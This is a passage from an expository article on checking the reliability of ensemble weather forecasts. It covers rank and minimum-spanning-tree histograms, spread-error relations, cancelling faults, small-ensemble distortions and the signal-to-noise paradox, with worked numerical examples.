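They tried both checks on the daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, using forecasts for 4,298 trading days from 1979 to 1995. Their crudest forecast, the same bell curve every day, produced a histogram with a hump in the middle and a wing at each end, because the market had more quiet days and more turbulent days than the curve allowed for. The squared deviations of the PIT values from their average were also strongly correlated from day to day, since turbulent days come in clusters. A model that adjusted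 the width of the curve to recent price movements removed the correlation and most of the hump and wings. Giving that model fatter tails improved the histogram slightly more.

The independence check catches faults that the histogram misses. In a simulation with the same kind of clustering, Diebold and colleagues used the long-run distribution of returns as the forecast every day. The histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the correlations showed that the forecast ignored the difference between calm and turbulent periods.

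Forecasts that look more than one step ahead cover overlapping periods, so their errors are related even when the forecasts are correct. For two-day forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest testing the odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately, with a stricter threshold for each.

Forecasters can use past outcomes to correct a whole distribution, just as they can correct a single probability. If 24% of outcomes have fallen in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, the forecaster can give that part a 24% probability in future forecasts.

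### Many variables at once

Whole maps have no natural order by which to rank them, because one map may be warmer than another over London but colder over Paris. Separate histograms for the two cities could both be flat even if the ensemble misjudged how often both freeze at the same time.

Smith and Hansen turn each map into a single number they can rank. They treat each member as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and find the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of lines that connects all the members. Then they replace each member in turn with the truth and measure the new tree. The truth's rank depends on how many of these trees are shorter than the original.

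Suppose three members forecast the temperatures in two towns as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) °C. The shortest tree connecting them has branches of 3 and 4, so its length is 7. If the truth is (9, 4), replacing the first member with it gives a tree of length 10, replacing the second gives 11, and replacing the third gives about 10.2. The original tree is the shortest of the four, so the truth goes into the first bin. An overfull first bin means that the truth often lies far from the members.

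Each tree leaves out one of the four points, either a member or the truth. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, the four tree lengths are exchangeable too, so the proof for ordinary ranks applies.

Their first example was the Ikeda system, a chaotic model of light in a ring-shaped cavity with two variables, x and y. They drew eight members from the system's true distribution in each of 5,000 cases. When the truth came from the same distribution, the tree histogram was flat. They then drew the true x and y independently of each other, each from its correct distribution. Ordinary rank histograms for x and y would both have been flat, but the tree histogram was not.

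The other example used 196 ECMWF forecasts from 2001 of the height of the pressure surface about five kilometres up over the Northern Hemisphere. Each of the 51 members was a point in 69,173 dimensions. An ordinary rank histogram for a single variable showed no clear fault at the longer lead times, but with fewer than four forecasts per bin it could have detected only a large one. When the histograms for 108 locations were added together, the end bins were overfull, but the locations were correlated, so Smith and Hansen could not say how much of the excess was due to chance. The tree histogram showed that the ensemble was unreliable after just one day, and that by day 10 the truth lay systematically far from the members.

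The result is persuasive evidence that the whole-map forecasts were imperfect, but the test is severe. In a space with so many dimensions, distances between points vary little, so a small fault that puts the truth slightly too far away can affect its rank in nearly every forecast. Smith and Hansen themselves say that no one should demand flat tree histograms from imperfect models. The ranking also depends on how the forecaster measures distance. With temperature in degrees and pressure in pascals, the pressure differences would determine almost the entire tree.

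Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared tree ranking with three other ways of ranking forecasts of ten variables. Tree ranking detected wrong correlations and wrong spread, but it cannot distinguish an ensemble that is too narrow from one that is biased. A simpler method averages each point's ranks over the variables, but a forecast that is too warm in one town and too cold in another can then look unbiased. They recommend using several of these methods and checking each variable separately first.

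## How should the spread of an ensemble relate to its error?

A rank histogram shows where the truth ranks among the ensemble members but not how far it lies from them, so forecasters also compare the spread with the size of the ensemble mean's error. In a reliable ensemble the two are nearly equal, and exchangeability determines the small difference between them.

Suppose the truth and the n ensemble members are exchangeable. Then any two of these n + 1 values have the same expected squared difference, D, so the expected squared error of a single member is also D.

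For every ensemble, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the mean plus the squared spread. The squared spread depends only on the differences between members. It is (n − 1)/n times half the average squared difference between two members, so its expected value is (n − 1)/n × D/2. Subtracting this from D gives

expected squared error of the mean = (n + 1)/n × D/2

Statisticians get rid of the factor (n − 1)/n by dividing the sum of the squared distances from the mean by n − 1 instead of n. The result is the ensemble variance, and its expected value is D/2. So

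expected squared error of the mean = (n + 1)/n × expected ensemble variance

The squared distances of the orchard's five members from their mean add up to 20. Dividing by one less than the number of members gives a variance of 20/4 = 5. If a reliable five-member system had that variance on average, its ensemble mean would have an average squared error of 6 and an RMSE of about 2.4 degrees.

The factor is 1.1 for ten members and 1.02 for 50, so the RMSE should exceed the spread by about 5% and 1%. Forecasters who divide by n rather than n − 1 when computing the variance need the larger factor (n + 1)/(n − 1), which is 1.22 for ten members and 1.04 for 50. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, Leutbecher advises correcting for ensemble size when there are 20 members or fewer, and considers the correction negligible for most purposes at 50.

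Leutbecher derived the factor for independent draws. Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that exchangeability is enough, and Dirkson and Buehner later gave a separate proof. The weaker assumption matters because ensemble members are dependent.

### Matching spread and error on average

The average spread of a reliable ensemble matches its RMSE only if forecasters average the variances before taking the square root. For spreads of 1 degree on one night and 3 degrees on the next, this method gives 2.24 degrees, while averaging the spreads directly gives 2. A reliable ensemble with many members has expected squared errors of 1 and 9 on those nights, so its RMSE is also 2.24. A forecaster who compared that RMSE with 2 would wrongly conclude that the spread was about 11% too small.

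Fortin and colleagues found both methods in the literature and showed that averaging the spreads directly is a mistake, because the result is too low unless the spread is the same every night. The shortfall grows as the spread varies more.

Many studies now report the spread-skill ratio, which is the spread divided by the RMSE, after correcting for ensemble size. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, multiplies the spread by the square root of (n + 1)/n before dividing. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead subtracts the ensemble variance divided by n from the squared error. With either correction, a reliable ensemble has a ratio close to 1. If the ensemble's bias is small, a ratio below 1 means it has too little spread.

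Bias inflates the error even when the spread is right. An otherwise reliable ensemble with a spread of 2 degrees and a bias of 1.5 has an RMSE of 2.5, which should be corrected by subtracting the bias rather than widening the ensemble. Without the bias, thermometer errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree would also raise the RMSE, from 2 to 2.24. Dirkson and Buehner describe how to subtract both effects, although this requires a good estimate of the observation errors. Spread and error can also match by accident when faults cancel each other.

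Chance also affects the ratio. If the errors follow a bell curve, the RMSE from 100 independent forecasts is typically off by about 7%, so a ratio of 0.9 is only weak evidence of a fault. Leutbecher estimates this uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive dates, much as Marzban and colleagues did for rank histograms.

Comparing spread with error has helped forecasters find and fix faults. Leutbecher recounts a study of ten-member ensembles from the Canadian, American and European (ECMWF) centres in May and June 2002. All three had too much spread early in the ten-day forecasts and too little later, though the ECMWF ensemble's later shortfall was fairly moderate after correcting for ensemble size. ECMWF later revised its model's physics, which made the members diverge faster. It could then shrink the starting perturbations by 30%, which removed the excess spread in the early days. In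 the tropics, the ensemble still had too little spread in 2009.

### Matching spread and error among similar forecasts

An ensemble's spread can match its error on average and still be wrong every night. Suppose calm and unsettled nights are equally common, and the minimum temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm nights and 3 degrees on unsettled ones. The table compares four ensembles, each with many members and the correct mean, so all have an RMSE of 2.24 degrees.

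| Spread on calm nights | Spread on unsettled nights | Average spread | Correlation between spread and size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.51 |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | None |
| 3 | 1 | 2.24 | −0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 0.51 |

For the ensemble with spreads of 3 and 1, the spread matches the error exactly on average, but it is three times too large on calm nights and three times too small on unsettled ones. Grouping the nights by spread shows the mismatch, because the nights with a spread of 1 have an RMSE of 3.

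To make this comparison with real forecasts, forecasters sort all the cases by spread and divide them into bins of equal size. They then plot the RMSE of each bin against its average spread. The points for a reliable ensemble lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal.

Leutbecher drew this diagram with 20 bins for four ensembles in the winter of 2008–09, using the height of the pressure surface about five kilometres up over the northern mid-latitudes. One day ahead, the Canadian ensemble was closest to the diagonal. The ensembles from ECMWF, the British Met Office and the American centre had too much spread in the bins with the largest spread and too little in the bins with the smallest. The ECMWF ensemble still had this fault at two days. Earlier studies had found the same fault at short range, but in the winter of 2006–07 the ECMWF ensemble's spread was close to ideal by day five.

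The Canadian ensemble's mean nevertheless had the largest RMSE of the four. ECMWF's mean had the smallest, and its ensemble also scored best on a measure of the whole predictive distribution. An ensemble's spread can match its error even when both are large.

The ensemble in the table with a constant spread of 2.24 degrees also passes the binned test, because all its nights fall in one group and the RMSE of that group is 2.24 degrees. But its spread cannot help a grower tell a calm night from an unsettled one.

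Small ensembles distort the diagram even when they are reliable. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, explain that the spread of a few members is a noisy estimate of the true uncertainty. The bin with the widest ensembles includes some that are wide only by chance, so its errors are smaller than expected from the spread. Likewise, the errors in the narrowest bin are larger than expected. This makes the line through the points too flat.

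When Spaeth and Roberts plot squared error against ensemble variance, a reliable ensemble has an expected slope of

variance of the true variance / (variance of the true variance + variance of the sampling noise)

The true variances are 1 on calm nights and 9 on unsettled nights, and the variance of these two values is 16. If the members follow a bell curve, the sampling noise has an average variance of 8.2 for 11 members, so the slope is 16/24.2, or 0.66. With 51 members, the slope is 0.91.

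The slope flattens more when the true uncertainty varies less. In one set of simulated forecasts, Spaeth and Roberts let the true variance differ from case to case with a standard deviation of about a quarter of its mean. By their formula, the slope is 0.24 with 11 ensemble members, 0.61 with 51 and 0.89 with 250, even though every forecast is perfectly reliable.

They recommend comparing the measured slope with the one expected for the size of the ensemble, which forecasters can estimate from the members without observations. The effect of ensemble size was substantial in ECMWF's forecasts of temperature several weeks ahead. It may also explain part of the flattening in Leutbecher's diagrams, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the ECMWF ensemble came close to the diagonal by day five with the same number of members.

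### Predicting the error on a single day

Spread is a poor predictor of the error on any one night, even in a perfect ensemble. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble mean is within 1 degree of the truth on about 26% of nights when the spread is 3 degrees, and is off by more than 1 degree on about 32% of nights when the spread is 1 degree. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, describe each error as a random draw from a distribution, and the spread estimates only the width of that distribution.

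For many years forecasters judged ensembles by the correlation between the spread and the size of the error. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that this correlation need not be high even for a perfect ensemble. They argued that it should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day, and that the spread should be most informative when it is unusually large or small. In forecasts from the American centre, they found that regional differences in the correlation were related to how much the spread varied in each region.

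The highest possible correlation follows from the bell curve. If the error is the spread multiplied by a standard normal draw, the average size of that draw is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The correlation between the spread and the absolute error is then

0.80 × standard deviation of the spread / √(mean squared spread − 0.64 × squared mean spread)

For spreads of 1 and 3 degrees, the correlation is 0.80 × 1/√(5 − 0.64 × 4), or 0.51. As the spread varies more relative to its mean, the correlation approaches 0.80, the limit that Grimit and Mass take from a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. With the typical variation in spread that Grimit and Mass report for real ensembles, a perfect ensemble would have a correlation between about 0.36 and 0.53.

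At a single place, if the spread of a perfect ensemble had a correlation of 0.36 with the size of its errors, it would account for only 13% of the daily variation in that size. This weakens one of Feng and colleagues' objections to ensembles, that spread accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

The limit also depends on the measure. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, give a limit of √(1/3), or 0.58, for the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error. For the same forecasts, with spreads of 1 and 3, the correlation is 0.40 on this measure and 0.51 on the other measure. Neither correlation can be used to tell whether the spread is the right size. Halving every spread, for example, leaves the correlation of 0.51 unchanged, as the last row of the table shows.

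Hopson and colleagues therefore compare the correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error with the correlation it would have if the ensemble were perfect, which they calculate by treating a randomly chosen member as the truth. For ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin, at lead times from one to ten days, the actual correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, and those for a perfect ensemble from 0.49 to 0.68. The ensemble achieved between about half and three-quarters of the possible correlation, so it performed much better than it would seem to from the actual correlations alone.

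They also tested a statistical model that needs less computation and predicts the expected error from the amount of rain in the forecast. Errors tend to be larger when the forecast is for heavy rain, so the model can predict them without using the spread. Its predictions correlated more strongly with the actual errors than the ensemble's spread did. When the researchers averaged the errors within bins, the statistical model was slightly better than the ensemble at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. For this river basin, the evidence that the varying spread is worth the extra computation is mixed.

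Hopson's *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) separates two questions that the correlation between spread and error combines. The first is whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble, and the second is whether a larger spread goes with larger expected errors. Hopson examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and forecasts of the Brahmaputra's flow, before and after statistical correction. The correction could make the relation as reliable as that of a perfect ensemble, but it lost potentially useful information in the changing spread, which a forecaster who looked only at reliability could miss. Hopson's later abstract, *Ensemble Forecasts with Useful Skill-Spread Relationships* (2014), adds that the spread of real ensembles often varies too little to be useful, whether or not they are well calibrated.

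Even in a perfect ensemble, the gain from a varying spread can be modest. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble whose spread varied as much as that of the more variable real ensembles. They compared the ensemble's predictions of its own error with those of a method that assumed the same error distribution every day. The ensemble's score was only 6% better, and the gain was largest when the spread was unusually large or small. When the outcomes were divided into ten categories, the improvement was 16% for users who cared only whether the truth fell in the same category as the forecast.

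### A bell curve with the right spread

The relation between spread and error involves only means and variances, so an ensemble can satisfy it even if its distribution has the wrong shape. In the cold-front example, the temperature is near −5 °C or near +5 °C with equal probability, with a mean of 0 °C and a variance of 26. Suppose an ensemble's members come from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. The expected ensemble variance is 26, and the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is 26 × (n + 1)/n, as in a reliable ensemble. The ensemble also passes the binned test if every night is like this one.

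The truth, however, keeps falling near −5 or +5 °C, the 16th and 84th percentiles of the bell curve. A rank histogram shows the same two humps as in the nine-member case. With many members the humps are sharper, because the truth falls in the second-lowest or second-highest tenth of the ensemble on about 70% of nights, instead of the expected 20%.

A bell curve can mislead a grower, as in the frost decision, but forecasts with two groups may be uncommon enough for it to do well overall. Van Schaeybroeck (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, found that replacing the raw members of ECMWF's ensemble with a bell curve consistently improved scores over Europe. A smooth curve removes some of the noise from having few members, and Bertossa and colleagues' figures suggest that only a small minority of temperature forecasts really have two peaks. The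 average score can still improve when the curve has large errors on the nights when the members split into two groups.

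## Can a forecast pass both tests and still be wrong?

An ensemble drawn from the wrong bell curve can have the right average spread, but its rank histogram may reveal the fault. Some faulty forecasts pass both tests. Hamill (2001) described one in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated it in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*.

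Suppose each night's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, centred on a value that changes from night to night. A chief forecaster assigns each night's forecast to one of three students at random. Ann puts the centre half a degree too high, Ben puts it half a degree too low, and Cara gets the centre right but uses a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees. None of their forecasts is correct. The table shows how often the actual temperature falls in different parts of the forecast distributions.

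| Forecaster | Lowest tenth | Middle tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (too warm) | 22% | 9% | 4% |
| Ben (too cold) | 4% | 9% | 22% |
| Cara (too wide) | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| All three together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The combined histogram of 10,000 simulated forecasts looked flat. It is not perfectly flat, but the share of outcomes below any percentile of the forecast is never off by more than 0.32 percentage points.

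Comparing spread with error hardly helps, because the two are nearly equal. The three variances are 1, 1 and 1.69, so the average spread is 1.11 degrees. The expected squared errors are 1.25, 1.25 and 1, so the RMSE is 1.08 degrees. It would take a few thousand independent forecasts to distinguish this difference from chance.

The faults still matter on any one night. If the true centre is 1 °C, the chance of frost is 16%, but Ann gives 7%, Cara 22% and Ben 31%. A fruit grower who should heat the orchard whenever the risk is above 10% will leave the heaters off when Ann makes the forecast.

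Another forecaster in the same simulation passes both tests exactly. Each night this "unfocused" forecaster gives half the probability to the correct bell curve and half to a copy shifted by 1 degree, up or down at random. The correct curve is the lower of the two on half the nights and the upper on the other half, matching the forecast's equal weights, so the histogram is flat. The forecast's variance is 1.25, and so is the expected squared error of its mean, which is always half a degree from the centre of the correct curve.

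The fault appears on unusual nights. In the simulation, the correct centre varies around normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so a centre 2 degrees above normal is about 12 times as common as one 3 degrees above. When the forecast consists of curves centred on those two values, the actual temperature comes from the lower curve 92% of the time. The forecast gives a 33% chance of a temperature more than 3 degrees above normal, but the real chance is 18%.

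### How errors cancel

Dirkson and Buehner explain why this can happen to ensembles in general. They start from the three conditions that a reliable ensemble meets over many forecasts, which are equal means, equal variances, and the same covariance between two members as between a member and the truth. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their departures from their own means.)

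Call the variance of a member Vm and the variance of the truth Vt, both measured over the whole set of forecasts. Call the covariance between two members Cmm and the covariance between a member and the truth Cmt. With many members, the ensemble mean has variance Cmm and covariance Cmt with the truth, so

squared spread = Vm − Cmm

squared error of the mean = Cmm + Vt − 2Cmt + bias²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

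squared spread − squared error = −bias² + (Vm − Vt) − 2(Cmm − Cmt)

The result also holds for small ensembles after the usual correction for size. In a reliable ensemble, all three terms on the right are zero. But the total is also zero when the terms cancel, as they do for the unfocused forecaster. Its members have a variance of 2.5 and the true variance is 2, so the variance term is +0.5. The covariances are 1.25 and 1, so the covariance term is −0.5.

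Bias can also cancel other errors. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the members were 0.3 too low on average and their variance was 0.09 too large, so spread matched error. The flaws still showed in the rank histogram, which had a slope and a dome. But a flawed ensemble can produce a flat histogram if it has no bias, its variance error is exactly twice its covariance error, and all the quantities follow bell curves. The errors of the ensemble mean then have the same distribution as the members' scatter around it.

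### Extremes forecast four times too often

Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment has 100,000 simulated forecasts with 50 members each. If the values are degrees above or below normal, the truth has a variance of 1 and the members have a variance of 4, so the members typically fall twice as far from normal as the truth does. The covariance is 3.30 between members and 1.80 between a member and the truth. The squared spread, 4 − 3.30 = 0.70, therefore equals the squared error, 3.30 + 1 − 3.60 = 0.70. The rank histogram is also flat.

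The real temperature is more than 1.64 degrees above normal on one night in 20. The ensemble members exceed that value 21% of the time, so the ensemble's average probability of such warmth is about four times the real frequency. When the ensemble mean is 2 degrees above normal, the ensemble gives a 66% chance of exceeding 1.64. The real temperature on those nights averages only 1.09 degrees above normal, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it almost never exceeds 1.64. The real chance reaches 50% only when the ensemble's probability is about 95%.

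On nights with a warm forecast, the truth falls among the coolest members, and on nights with a cold forecast, it falls among the warmest. When the forecast is close to normal, the truth falls near the middle. Together these nights fill every bin equally, but the errors are far from random. Multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.54 would cut its RMSE from 0.84 to 0.15.

A third experiment, with a member variance of 0.6, has the opposite fault. Spread again matches error and the histogram is flat, but the truth lies among the most extreme members. The ensemble gives the one-in-20 event an average probability of under 2%.

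### A Canadian example

Probably few working ensembles have a variance four times too large, so it matters whether milder versions of this error occur in practice. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member global ensemble for 12 July to 12 September. The forecasts were for the 925 hPa pressure level, several hundred metres above sea level, and the analysis from Canada's separate single-forecast system was used as the truth.

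Over much of the southeastern United States, the ensemble members varied substantially more than the analysis did, but twice the covariance error was about as large as the variance error. After the researchers allowed for bias, the gap between spread and error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank histogram was also roughly flat once they removed the average bias at each grid point. Yet the ensemble forecast the warmest 5% of temperatures too often.

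This example covers one region over two months, and Dirkson and Buehner chose it because the errors cancelled there. Sampling error is large because there are only about 60 dates and neighbouring days are alike. Dirkson and Buehner also found that the variance and covariance errors tended to have the same sign, and similar patterns on the map, in other regions, at other heights and for other variables. Errors of the same sign partly cancel in the formula, so comparing spread with error may often understate these errors.

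### When more spread is the wrong remedy

Forecasting centres often tune their ensembles by comparing spread with error, and add spread when it is smaller than the error. Dirkson and Buehner show how this can go wrong, using a case that Marzban and colleagues had also simulated. As before, the members vary around normal twice as much as the truth does, but the correlation is now 0.9 both between any two members and between each member and the truth. The spread is 0.63, the RMSE is 1, and the histogram is U-shaped. Forecasters would usually conclude that the ensemble needs more spread.

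The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal, which halves the spread. For a large ensemble, the table compares this correction with adding random noise to each member until the spread matches the error.

| Ensemble | Member variance | Spread | RMSE of the mean | Average forecast chance of a one-in-20 warm night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 21% |
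| With added noise | 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22% |
| With departures halved | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 5% |

The noisy ensemble passes both tests, but its members have drifted further from the real climatology, and each one is a worse forecast than before, with an RMSE of 1.41 instead of 1.18. The added noise does make the ensemble's ranges more reliable. A range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time now does so, up from 70% in the original ensemble. The larger problem is that a forecaster who sees both tests passed has no reason to look for the correction that would cut the error by two-thirds.

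Wilks had used this case in 2011 and called the ensemble underdispersive, which correctly describes the members' scatter around their own mean. Dirkson and Buehner object that the word suggests the wrong remedy, because the scatter looks too small only when the mean is so far off.

They then worked out the right correction for a wide range of unbiased ensembles, rescaling the ensemble mean and the members' scatter around it separately. The scatter always needed to shrink when spread exceeded error, but when spread was smaller than error, the scatter sometimes needed to grow and sometimes to shrink. It is safe to add spread because it is smaller than error only if the members' climatological variance is right, or if that variance is too small and the members also correlate more strongly with each other than with the truth.

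### Looking at groups of forecasts

The faults cancel over the whole set of forecasts, so splitting the set can reveal them. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) is one of the papers that study separate histograms for groups of similar forecasts. Bishop and Shanley (2008) did this for an ensemble with too much climatological variance, grouping the forecasts by how far the ensemble mean lay from normal. The overall histogram was flat, but the separate ones showed the fault.

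Separate histograms for the three students would reveal their faults just as quickly, but they require a record of who made each forecast. A real ensemble's biases may depend on something nobody has thought to record. Every split leaves fewer forecasts in each group. The forecaster must also group the forecasts by what was known beforehand, because even in a reliable ensemble the truth will rank low on the nights that turn out coldest.

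A reliability diagram compares the forecast probabilities of an event with how often it happened. For frost, the forecaster collects all the nights with a forecast probability near 10% and works out how often frost followed, then does the same near 20%, 30% and so on. Each group gives one point, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the probabilities are right, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the event happens less often than forecast. A line flatter than the diagonal means the forecasts are overconfident, and a steeper line means they are too cautious.

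In Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment, the diagram for the one-in-20 warm night lies well below the diagonal, but the choice of event matters. When the members depart twice as far from normal as the truth and all the correlations are 0.9, a diagram for "warmer than normal" looks perfect, because doubling a departure never moves a temperature from one side of normal to the other. Only diagrams for more extreme events reveal the problem, and those events provide the fewest cases.

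### Comparing climatologies

Gneiting and colleagues recommend another check, which needs no grouping. It pools the predictive distributions into one and compares this with the distribution of the outcomes. For the three students, the pooled distribution has a variance of 2.40 and the outcomes have a variance of 2. For the unfocused forecaster, the variances are 2.5 and 2. In both cases the pooled distribution is too spread out.

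Marzban and colleagues similarly plotted forecast quantiles against observed ones. They used a ten-member ensemble's two-day forecasts of temperature and wind speed at 90 American weather stations from 1987 to 2005. At some stations the forecasts had a simple bias or the wrong climatological variance. At others the tails of the forecast distribution were too light or too heavy, or the forecast and observed distributions had little in common.

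Comparing the pooled forecasts with the climatology is a weak check by itself. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who gets the sign wrong every time, for example predicting 2 degrees above normal when the correct centre is 2 degrees below. The pooled forecasts match the climatology perfectly, but a rank histogram would reject this forecaster immediately, so the two checks work best together. Johnson and Bowler pointed out in 2009 that if an unbiased ensemble has the right climatological variance and its spread matches its error, it must also have the right covariances. This follows from the formula because two of its three terms are zero, so the total is zero too.

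Dirkson and Buehner prefer to measure the three conditions directly. Their diagnostic gives the difference in means, the difference in climatological variances, and the correlation between two members minus the correlation between a member and the truth. For the ensemble that needed its departures halved, the three numbers are 0, +3 and 0, which identifies the climatological variance as the only fault. Adding noise changes them to 0, +3.6 and −0.06, so the diagnostic shows that the noise makes the ensemble worse, even though it improves the results of the other tests.

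The diagnostic uses only means, variances and correlations, so it too can miss errors. A bell curve with the mean and variance of the cold-front example satisfies all three conditions, although the real temperatures fall into two groups. An ensemble with a spread of 3 degrees on calm nights and 1 degree on unsettled nights also satisfies them when the true spreads are the reverse. A rank histogram reveals both errors. The diagnostic also needs a good estimate of the observation errors and a long record. A variance estimated from 60 independent days is typically off by about 18%.

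### Small ensembles distort these checks

Grouping forecasts by what the ensemble predicted can make a reliable ensemble look faulty. Rupp and colleagues showed in 2025 that small ensembles flatten the relation between spread and error. Spaeth and Roberts found the same effect in reliability diagrams and in plots of the truth against the ensemble mean. When a ten-member ensemble gives an event a high probability, this is often partly due to chance in sampling the members, so such events happen less often than forecast.

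The expected slope of a reliable ensemble's line in a reliability diagram follows the same formula as for spread and error, with the true probability in place of the true variance.

Spaeth and Roberts tested this on ten-member forecasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead, which ECMWF had run with its current model for past dates between 2005 and 2024. For temperatures in the middle third of the climatological range, the observed frequency rose by only 0.128 of a percentage point for each extra point of forecast probability. This matched the slope they expected from a reliable ensemble of that size, although such a low slope looks like a serious failure. For the warmest third, the observed slope was 0.592 and the expected one 0.586.

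The middle third does worse because its true probability hardly changes from week to week. With ten members, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points when the true probability is one third. A slope of 0.128 implies that the true probability itself varies by only about 6 points.

The forecast system may be reliable, but its ten-member probabilities can't be taken at face value. In Spaeth and Roberts's figures, 90% of the forecasts for the middle third gave probabilities between 10% and 60%, but the corresponding real frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. With 100 members, the forecasts ranged from 19% to 41% and the real frequencies from 23% to 36%, so the larger ensemble's probabilities were closer to the real frequencies. The comparison used only 20 starting dates, so its exact figures are uncertain.

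The same slope can therefore indicate a fault in one ensemble but not in another. In Dirkson and Buehner's second experiment, the truth rises by about 0.54 degrees for each degree the ensemble mean rises, although a reliable 50-member ensemble would have a slope close to 1. A reliable ten-member ensemble would have about the same slope of 0.54 if only a tenth of the weather's variance were predictable. Comparing the measured slope with the one expected for the ensemble's size avoids mistaking the effect of a small ensemble for a fault, but real faults are still harder to see in a small ensemble because it lowers the slope for good and bad forecasts alike.

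### Better at predicting reality than itself

In a reliable ensemble, the mean of the other members predicts any one member as well as it predicts the truth. In some long-range forecasts, the ensemble mean predicts the truth better than it predicts a member, which climate scientists call the signal-to-noise paradox. They measure it with the ratio of predictable components, which is the correlation of the ensemble mean with the truth divided by its correlation with a single member. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1.

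An ensemble can have this fault and pass both tests. Suppose the real departures from normal consist of a predictable signal with a variance of 0.36 and unpredictable noise with a variance of 0.64. The members contain the same signal at half strength, with a variance of 0.09, and noise with a variance of 0.73, which is the squared spread. The ensemble mean misses half the signal and all the noise, so its squared error is 0.09 + 0.64, also 0.73. If the signal and noise follow bell curves, the histogram is flat. But the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.60 with the truth and 0.33 with a member, a ratio of 1.8.

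In that example the members vary slightly less than the real weather. The finding seems most paradoxical when their total variance matches that of the real weather. Raising the noise to 0.91 makes the two equal, and the spread then exceeds the RMSE by 12%. Seasonal forecasters would struggle to notice this, because an RMSE estimated from 40 winters is typically off by about 11%.

Most of the evidence concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure pattern that affects European winters. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* found, with more than 99% certainty, that a seasonal model made the predictable part of the oscillation too weak. *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models* reports the same problem in forecasts several weeks ahead, particularly over the North Atlantic, but not in the first two weeks. It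 links the weak signals to large-scale wind patterns that die out too quickly in the models.

*Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* is more cautious and criticises that work for using small ensembles and giving no uncertainty ranges. It examines 100-member ECMWF forecasts from 80 starting dates between 2001 and 2020. The ratio for the daily oscillation was well above 1 at some lead times, but chance must have played a part, because the correlations, spreads and variances measured at those lead times could not occur together in a large sample. Averages over days 16 to 45 in winter gave firmer evidence of a fault, with a ratio of about 1.5. However, when the researchers ran a coarser version of the model with ten members from 3,120 dates between 1959 and 2023, the ratio for daily values was close to 1 at every lead time.

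Researchers disagree about the cause. Proposed explanations include weak links between the tropics and higher latitudes, poor coupling of air and sea, and changes over decades in how predictable the oscillation is. Nearly 40 scientists met in Oxford in September 2023 to look for a resolution, as Weisheimer, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) report in *Workshop on the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*. How to measure the ratio is also still under discussion, and *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (2026) proposes a less biased way to estimate it.

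A forecaster who trusts the finding can increase the ensemble mean's departures from normal. In the example above, doubling them would cut the RMSE from 0.85 to 0.80. If the high ratio was due to chance, doing so would make the forecasts worse. For daily values, the long ECMWF record gives no reason to apply this correction.

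## How are two reliable forecasts compared?

A forecast that always gives the climatological chance of frost is reliable, but it provides the fruit grower with no information specific to Saturday night. A forecast that gives a 2% chance on some nights and 60% on others can be just as reliable and far more useful.

These forecasts differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast and not on the outcome, so it doesn't make a forecast good by itself. For example, an ensemble of five identical forecasts of 2 °C is perfectly sharp, whatever the temperature turns out to be. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness "subject to calibration", which means choosing the sharpest of the reliable forecasts. Their simulation with the three students also included a forecaster who knew the correct bell curve each night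 and one who always gave climatology. Both had flat histograms, but the range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time was 3.29 degrees wide for the first forecaster and 4.65 degrees wide for the second.

A fully reliable forecast can't be sharper on average than the true distribution. Suppose a forecaster issues the same distribution on many nights and the outcomes follow it. The forecast's variance then equals the average variance of the true distributions on those nights plus the variance of their means. The second term comes from the forecaster's lack of information about each night, and it can't be negative.

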